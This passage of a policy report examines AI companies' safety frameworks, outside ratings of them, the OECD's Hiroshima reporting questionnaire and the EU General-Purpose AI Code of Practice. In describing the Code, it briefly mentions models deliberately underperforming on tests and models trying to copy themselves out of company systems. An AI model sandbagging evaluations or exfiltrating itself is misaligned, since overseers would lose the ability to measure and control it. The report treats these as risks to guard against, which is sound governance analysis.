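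Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks and 52% of those that strengthened them. Under the lenient definition, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but more likely to be vague about a weakening. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may just describe the new features they worked on.

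The averages also exclude the revisions at both extremes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Including Anthropic's redlined revisions would lower the rates, because every change in them is visible.

The main weakness is the coding. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the repeat coding used to check it. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the commitments independently. Zhu had also written the coding rules and expected to find silent changes. Another weakness is that Anthropic is one of the companies under study, though the results are not flattering to it.

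The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed less on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on this question was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Still, their strict rates on that sample were 52% and 55%, not far from Zhu's 58%.

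The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed codings, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops further, to 49%, if one announced change makes a whole section of a framework count as announced. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that companies leave about half or more of their changes unclear, but the share they never mention could be quite different from 30%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

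### Newer scores

The most recent broad ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent it to a panel of seven experts, who graded each company from A to F in up to six areas. For one of these areas, safety frameworks, the institute used indicators developed by SaferAI but left the grading to the panel. The grades can be compared with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

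| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but its grade still rose. The panel considered its framework the most detailed and credited it for outside reviews of its risk reports. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much this reviewer marked Anthropic down or whether others disagreed. The panel also gained a member between editions, which alone could explain a small change in the grade.

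Zhu's figures for the same rewrite suggest another explanation. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments and strengthened four, but it also added 26. A reviewer who reads only the new version sees the additions and may not notice what was removed. The panel did notice the loss of the pause commitment, which had been in the news. It would have been much harder to notice that Anthropic had also stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

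The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. METR had counted six companies whose frameworks contained both halting rules, including these four. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic and Meta made their changes in 2026, after METR's count, so the number might be lower in a new edition of *Common Elements*.

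These grades also measure things other than frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published frameworks, each got a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams. The index also leaves out seven of the twelve companies that have published a framework. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026, and because it keeps its criteria fixed, its scores are better suited to tracking a company over time.

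Percentages from different raters are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon's safety policy 58% in a rapid review, and SaferAI later gave Amazon's framework 18%. The reviewers used different criteria and read different documents, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that Amazon had become worse.

### When a score becomes a standard

When SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, said they were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, as Chow (2024) reported in TIME. Criteria can work as a standard only if a company can find out in advance what it must do and someone whose opinion matters to the company expects it to comply.

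SaferAI's criteria meet the first condition fairly well, because the checklists and weights are public and a company could go through them line by line. But they have no pass mark, so a company that scores 34% has neither complied nor failed. The Future of Life Institute gives failing grades, but each panel member decides how much weight to give each indicator. A company can read the panel's recommendations, but it cannot work out beforehand what would raise its grade from a C to a B. METR's nine elements set no minimum.

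The second condition depends on other people. Stelling and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their assessment to find gaps in the law, and that investors could use it to judge a company's exposure to risk. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. So far the raters have little other leverage. xAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, though it had returned earlier editions, and the institute could only record this. Meta's grade improved after it published a fuller framework, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching at the time, so the ranking may not have influenced its decision to publish.

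Criteria can also gain authority when other organisations borrow them, as the Future of Life Institute did with SaferAI's. METR's ideas could enter official rules more directly, because it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Criteria can become a standard in these ways without anyone formally adopting them, so it matters who wrote them and how.

Going by the procedures they describe, none of the raters would meet ISEAL's requirements for standard-setting. ISEAL requires public consultation, published replies to the comments and a decision by a balanced group that no single interest controls. SaferAI's staff adapted the 65 criteria from a risk management framework whose lead author was Campos, and then did the scoring themselves. Many of the criteria overlap with practices that had broad support in an earlier survey of experts, but a survey does not let companies or the public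 object to a particular requirement. The Future of Life Institute chose its own panel of academics and people from non-profits. It screened them for conflicts of interest, which is sensible for judges but meant that the companies were not represented.

METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and these companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. This support matters little for a catalogue, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a threshold. It would matter more if METR began deciding which thresholds were good enough, because it would be judging companies whose cooperation it needs for its other work.

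It may be unfair to hold raters to ISEAL's rules, because much of the value of their scores comes from their independence from the companies. Consultation could also make the criteria weaker, as van der Ven's study of sustainability standards suggests, and AI companies have far more staff to write comments than most of their critics do. But if a regulator or a large customer started to require a minimum SaferAI score, companies could reasonably ask why a criterion was given a particular weight, and SaferAI would have no agreed procedure for answering them.

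Criteria taken from the industry's own practice can also weaken when that practice does. One of the institute's reviewers observed that all the developers now allow themselves to apply their frameworks more loosely when competitors are less strict. If the leading companies drop a commitment, it becomes less common in METR's catalogue and the peer ceiling falls. SaferAI's 65 criteria would not change, because they come mainly from industries that AI companies do not control.

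## The OECD's Hiroshima Process reporting framework

SaferAI had to compare twelve documents that companies had organised in different ways. Comparing them would be easier if every company answered the same questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, has offered a questionnaire for this purpose since February 2025. The OECD calls it a reporting framework, but unlike a safety framework, it sets no rules. Companies use it only to describe what they do, which may include their safety frameworks.

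### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Later that year the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and developing technical standards, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

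At first nobody was responsible for checking who followed the code. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento called for tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct", in a declaration that the advocacy group CAIDP quotes in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. The ministers gave the job to the OECD.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped shape the questions, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. These companies therefore helped write questions about themselves, much as ISEAL's founders wrote rules for their own conduct, though SaferAI also took part. Between July and September 2024, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, a page on the British government's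 website. The OECD launched the finished version at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

### What the OECD asks and what it checks

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The first two sections contain 16 of the questions and deal with finding and reducing risks. The other five cover information about models, internal governance and incidents, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and the benefits of AI to society. Two questions in the last section are about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and have little to do with severe risks.

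All but one of the questions are open-ended, and answers can be any length. The organisation confirms that it has answered truthfully, and the OECD publishes the report in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information.

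Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form appear with their names and logos on a web page under the "HAIP Brand". They must report every year to stay on the page. The OECD says that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

The OECD can also remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that was "not in line with its submission". For example, it could remove a company that reported outside testing before every release and then skipped it. However, the OECD does not examine the reports, so somebody else would have to notice the discrepancy, and its published rules include no complaints procedure.

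### How two developers answered

Anthropic (2025) answered all 39 questions in ten pages, including the text of the questions. One was, "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" This is the central question for any safety framework, because testing achieves little unless the company acts on the results. Anthropic answered with a single sentence directing readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

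Another question was, "Are relevant staff trained on your organization's governance policies and risk management practices?" Anthropic answered this one directly, saying that all staff have security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards. They also learn about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy when they join, and hear updates at company-wide meetings.

More than 30 of Anthropic's answers do little more than link to other pages. Bogen and colleagues list OpenAI's report at 30 pages, three times the length of Anthropic's. They describe two styles among developers of general-purpose models, without naming companies. Some developers gave short, uniform answers with links, as Anthropic did. Others wrote at length about their governance but relied heavily on documents they had already published, such as preparedness frameworks, and were vague about how those policies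 worked in practice. The mention of preparedness frameworks suggests that the second group includes OpenAI. If so, readers may not learn much more from its extra 20 pages about what happens after a worrying test result.

Links let a company keep one account of its practices up to date instead of several. But the company can rewrite a linked page after confirming that its report is accurate, and a reader who returns a year later may not be able to tell what changed. Zhu found a similar problem with safety frameworks that companies replaced without changing the version number.

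### The first round of reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several Japanese telecoms companies and a Korean preparatory school. There were 24 reports by late November and 25 by the end of the year.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 reports, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Larger technology companies were more likely to consider risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds. Companies that serve consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Only a few organisations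 were looking into security problems specific to artificial general intelligence.

The OECD (2025) said in its press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the evidence was the developers' own unverified reports.

Bogen and colleagues, who studied all 24 reports available in November 2025, were more critical. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about specific models, and one concentrated on specific models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find one describing how it tested a specific model and the other describing a general testing policy. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI in their own work or products.

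Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it had worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute some of this vagueness to how the questions were written. A company asked whether it has a privacy policy can truthfully answer yes without explaining how it keeps personal details out of its training data.

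Bogen and colleagues also surveyed people who work on AI, recruiting them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. They received 110 responses, with researchers as the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the reporting framework but not in detail. This figure does not represent the field as a whole, because people who answer a survey on this subject probably know more about it than most. That suggests few customers use the reports to choose a supplier. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports, are among its donors, and that one of the study's researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out.

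### Why companies object to a ranking

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most interviewees had drafted their organisation's report. Some wrote for international bodies, and others for regulators, business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. This explains some of the variation that Bogen and colleagues found, because an engineer at a client company needs more technical detail than a student looking for a job.

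In June, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for judging the reports, along with a sample ranking, at a meeting in Tokyo with most of the interviewees and some government officials. Some participants objected strongly. Slides from the University of Tokyo (2025) record a preference for keeping the process "voluntary and non-evaluative". The OECD warned in its summary that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part.

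The objection to ranking has some merit. If a ranking rewards polished answers, a company that admits a weakness will do worse than one that hides it, and a company that dislikes its position can stop reporting. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for a good score. But the objection came from the people whose work would be ranked, and they would probably object even to a good ranking. Bogen and colleagues point out that the lack of comparison can also discourage companies from reporting. A developer with unusually careful practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot see that it is more careful than its competitors.

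ISEAL's members also dislike rankings, but they accept evaluations that cover only whether each member follows the code. AI companies could likewise reject rankings and still let someone check their answers. Ema and colleagues call verification a fundamental prerequisite, although they suggest leaving audits to a separate scheme.

### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation. The framework has questions suited to each of three roles: model developers, companies that build applications on models, and deployers. The OECD also simplified the form, mainly for small and medium-sized firms, and added questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

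These changes address much of what participants had complained about, and they make it possible to count answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use the new version build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to cover factors such as the tools it could use and the data it could reach. This finding is useful because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. The figures are still based on what organisations say about themselves, and their answers need checking whether they are ticked boxes or paragraphs.

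More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and published them on 2 October. About 20 came from organisations that had pledged. The OECD has since set 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next analysis, so organisations that missed the September date can still be included.

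Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but reported anyway, and Google also appears to have reported. The table is based on the OECD's list of published reports and covers eight large developers up to the end of November 2026.

| Company | Helped shape the questions | 2025 report | Reported under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 23 pages | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 pages | Yes |
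| Cohere | No | None | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 28 pages | Apparently |
| Meta | Yes | None | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | 60 pages | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | None | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | 30 pages | Yes |

Mistral AI helped design the questionnaire and pledged to complete it, but has not submitted a report. It also missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. Amazon's case is less serious because its first report dates from 31 October 2025 and its next was only a month overdue.

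Six of the twelve companies that METR found to have safety frameworks have reported to the OECD at least once. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI have not. G42 may not have been able to. Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rules excluded organisations from the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based.

The focus on small firms has changed who takes part. Nine of the 31 organisations were French, up from none in 2025, probably partly because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. One of the nine was RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. These reports may be valuable to other small firms, but they contain little about severe risks from frontier models. The larger total does not mean that more frontier developers are reporting.

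### Reporting without naming a risk

A company could answer all 39 of the original questions without naming any danger that its AI poses. The first question is about how the company defines and classifies risks, and the company could reply that it sorts them into low, medium and high. Most of the others are about its methods, policies, research and partnerships. None of Anthropic's eight answers in the section on identifying risks names a danger, although its safety framework discusses several at length.

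To judge a safeguard, readers need to know which risk it is meant to address. A company that reports testing its model thoroughly may have tested it for offensive language but never for help with biological weapons.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the OECD's reporting framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They recommend asking companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address them. They also searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. None of the top 100 mentioned the risk that developers will neglect safety in a race with competitors, which experts had rated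 among the most severe.

The study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies may manage risks that they do not discuss in public. It draws on annual reports and other company documents, so it does not test the OECD's questionnaire. But it suggests that companies will write about familiar risks when they can choose which risks to cover, as the OECD's original questions allow.

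The case for open questions is that they bring in companies that a stricter form would deter, and that companies learn from answering them. The first claim has some support, since at least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, and some of the others had reported so late in 2025 that their next report was barely due. On the second, many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing a report had made departments talk to each other and build a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethics at the software company Salesforce, also argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that a common language for describing their practices would help companies, which face national rules that define risk differently.

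These are mostly the views of participants, who benefit if others take the reports seriously. Bogen and colleagues asked reporting organisations whether the process had led them to change their policies, but did not publish a count of the answers. Better communication between legal and technical teams is useful, but it does little to show that a model is safer.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. A checklist of risks, with a line to describe the safeguard for each, would add little work even for a small firm. Companies might still resist, since ticking "loss of control" in a public document could worry investors. That would be a reason to ask every company the same question, so that none looks dangerous just for being candid.

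### What reporting can do on its own

Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting with the early years of climate reporting, when companies described their emissions in inconsistent ways. Researchers compared the results, and in 2017 a task force recommended a common format, which was later incorporated into international standards. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that after Britain made emissions reporting compulsory for listed companies, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. This history supports starting with voluntary reports, but the measured improvement followed a legal requirement. Emissions are also easier to report because companies can count them in tonnes, while the risk of losing control of a model has no such unit.

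The OECD's framework has no legal force, but like ISEAL, and unlike the Seoul hosts, the OECD keeps a public, dated list of who has reported, so anyone can see that Mistral AI has not. The OECD also states that a listing is not a certificate, which limits what companies may read into it. ISEAL's rules on claims serve partly the same purpose. Companies can learn from each other's reports and from the common practices the OECD identifies in them. ISEAL requires more openness about failures, because its members must publish negative findings about their own schemes, while a company reporting to the OECD can leave its failures out.

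Reporting cannot provide assurance, which at ISEAL comes from an independent evaluator. It also sets no minimum, because an organisation that accurately describes weak safeguards has met every requirement. The OECD is in some ways better placed than ISEAL to judge companies, because it answers to governments and not to the organisations that report, but its governments asked it for a voluntary tool. In the EU, by contrast, the law requires developers to provide information to the regulator. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two members of CeSIA, estimates that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 are on subjects that EU rules also cover, so a developer could reuse much of the same material. However, CeSIA found strong or partial alignment for only 58% of those questions, or a little under half of all the questions.

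Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could favour organisations with meaningful reports when awarding contracts. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part, as development agencies' money did for ISEAL's members, but also a stronger reason to exaggerate. They also propose that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. This would help limit exaggeration without requiring the OECD to audit anyone itself. A company that had never had an outside audit would have to leave this section blank.

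## The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks, and the regulator can fine them if they neglect this duty. By contrast, an organisation that ignores the OECD's questions loses, at most, the display of its logo on a web page. The Act states the duty in a few lines, and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) details how a developer can fulfil it. Two of the Code's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, specifies what a safety framework must contain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought this chapter was the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

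### What the law requires and what a developer can choose

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

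The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

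A developer in this group must fulfil the four duties, but it can choose how to show that it does. It can sign the EU Code and follow it, or use other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that does not sign must still test its models and report incidents, and must also persuade the regulator that its own approach is adequate.

It is less clear how much legal protection signing gives. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the chapter itself, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than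 other developers. In practice, this probably means that the regulator starts from a text both it and the developer know.

The EU Code also affects developers that have not signed it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers the Code when judging the alternatives they propose. The OECD's policy database aptly calls it a "co-regulatory instrument" (OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026)), since the Code is voluntary but helps to interpret the AI Act, which is compulsory.

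The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### How experts and companies wrote it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three chairs and six vice-chairs were responsible for the safety chapter, among them Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and representatives of EU countries, contributed to the whole EU Code, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. The drafters published three drafts and revised the text after each. The final version was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July.

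The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists separate workshops for developers among the ways of giving feedback. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that year that developers had privileged access. The Act partly explains the difference, since it lets the regulator invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups may "support the process". The drafters also needed to know what was technically feasible, and the developers had most of that knowledge. But published minutes of the workshops would have let others see which changes the companies asked for, as ISEAL's comment logs do.

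Outside the drafting process, technology businesses also pressed the Commission to postpone enforcement of the Act, but it declined at the time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. OpenAI writes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it "contributed to and endorsed" the EU Code.

It is hard to tell how far this access weakened the text. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the third draft with companies' documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. Much of the draft therefore had some precedent in the industry, which made it easier to accept. However, a company's passage may be much weaker than the measure it resembles.

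Another dispute concerned which risks should count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Harms to rights may be more likely to occur soon, but they would be harder for developers to quantify. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights appear in a broader list that developers consult when looking for further risks, so the side focused on extreme dangers largely prevailed.

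### What a framework must contain

The safety chapter has ten commitments, each divided into more specific measures. Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a safety framework, puts it into practice and keeps it up to date. The framework must include:

- the points during a model's development at which the company will run extra, lighter tests
- the levels of risk it recognises, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable
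- the safeguards it would need at each level
- estimates of when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
- who is responsible for managing the risks
- how it will update the framework

A company can use ranges or probabilities to estimate when its models will reach a new level, but it has to state its assumptions. If it expects a model to reach that level within six months, it has less excuse for not having started on the safeguards.

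The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, the company assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must record every departure from the framework and the reason for it.

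Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. If companies comply, there should be fewer of the silent revisions that Zhu found. A changelog that described less frequent reviews as an adjusted schedule could at least be challenged for not explaining how the commitment changed.

A company can have all these components without being safe. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the EU Code, for companies to adapt, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

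### Finding and measuring the risks

Commitment 2 requires a company to assess the four named risks, search for others, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. Signatories of the EU Code must name risks in their reports to the AI Office, whereas the OECD's original questionnaire let companies report without naming any. OpenAI removed AI-driven persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but because it has signed the EU Code, it must still assess harmful manipulation, one of the four named risks.

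Commitment 3 covers risk analysis. A company worried about biological weapons, for example, gathers background information from sources such as past incidents and expert interviews, and tests what its model can do. It works out the steps someone might take to cause harm with the model's help and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be, using either a number or a label such as "moderate". After release, it monitors how people use the model.

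The tests must bring out the model's full abilities, as far as current methods allow. Testers must put in at least as much effort as a realistic attacker would and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Several of the frameworks that METR catalogued contain no such commitment.

### Measure 4.1 applied to OpenAI's Critical threshold

Commitment 4 covers the decision itself. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are based mainly on what a model can do and are therefore close to capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and each of the four named risks must have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

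OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a useful test because OpenAI has signed the EU Code and one of its models has crossed the threshold. In brief, a model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or devise a new kind of attack.

**Does it describe a capability?** Yes, it describes what the model can do, so it meets the first requirement.

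OpenAI's Critical threshold is only partly measurable. OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be. It rated Astra Critical partly because the model found and used two unknown flaws during a test, but another company could have decided that two were too few. A more measurable threshold might require a model to break into, say, five out of ten specified systems within a week. The EU Code does not define "measurable", so it is unclear whether OpenAI's wording is precise enough. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues more broadly that the EU Code gives too little practical guidance on turning such requirements into a working system.

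Until Astra, OpenAI's 2025 framework had a tier that its models had not reached. Astra has now reached Critical, the framework's top level. To meet Measure 4.1 for Astra, OpenAI needs a further level for cybersecurity, either in a revised framework or in the separate document that it keeps for regulators. Without one, OpenAI has no next level to forecast and no agreed point at which it must strengthen its safeguards again.

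Reaching a tier does not by itself require a company to stop. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The EU Code does not specify how large the margin should be, or whether Astra's results in OpenAI's jailbreak tests would be good enough.

Measure 4.2 commits signatories to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary withhold it or withdraw it from the market. This is close to the Seoul promise, but a regulator now receives the company's reasoning.

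The measure has no exception for competition. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, although their own frameworks make exceptions for competition from less careful rivals. The companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they could try to take competitors into account there, but they would have to justify this to the AI Office.

### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. It suggests several, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or giving only vetted users access at first, but the company chooses which to use.

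Commitment 6 concerns theft and unauthorised access. Each company must state which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and criminal groups. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The EU Code describes a criminal group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The minimum does not explicitly include state hackers, but a company must add any other attackers it expects.

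An appendix lists protections, such as encrypting the model's weights and keeping a register of every copy. A company can use others instead if they achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt from this commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model's weights.

### Reports and outside evaluators

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model (Commitment 7). In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be, describes the safeguards and their limitations, and gives all the test results relevant to understanding the risks. OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report serve a similar purpose but are internal.

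The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and can ask for more. For example, if a company reports that its model failed a test on making a virus, the samples could show that the model refused to answer, which would be weak evidence about its abilities.

The company updates the report when something undermines its reasoning, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send its main justification without delay.

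Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier model that has been through the whole process. A company can also skip this if it searches early, for example with an open call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These requirements go further than any of the frameworks SaferAI scored.

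The developer chooses its own evaluators, so the definitions of "independent" and "qualified" matter a great deal. The EU Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposed scoring system for both qualities to experts from 19 organisations. The workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, records generally positive feedback but also concerns, and some participants suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The field is small, so a very strict test might leave too few evaluators. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

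### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility, provide the people and money to carry them out, and encourage a healthy attitude to risk. A company can satisfy the first part by following a model arrangement:

1. **Oversight.** A committee of the board supervises how the company manages risk.
2. **Ownership.** Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
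3. **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks on them and must not run research or products.
4. **Assurance.** An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the system is adequate, with help from outside auditors "as appropriate".

The third role matters most when a launch date is near, because a head of product who is also the chief risk officer has an incentive to judge the risk acceptable. SaferAI's scores suggest that many developers fell far short on the third and fourth roles.

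The wording still leaves many questions open, such as whether a safety team that reports to the head of research is independent enough, or when outside assurance becomes "appropriate". On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a report on these questions, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It covers all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

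The report interprets the measures much as a court would, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two principles of EU law. Proportionality limits how much a rule can demand for a given purpose, and *effet utile* favours a reading that gives the rule practical effect. For the safety team, proportionality might excuse a small start-up from hiring a separate executive, while *effet utile* would count against a large developer if the person being monitored could overrule the monitor.

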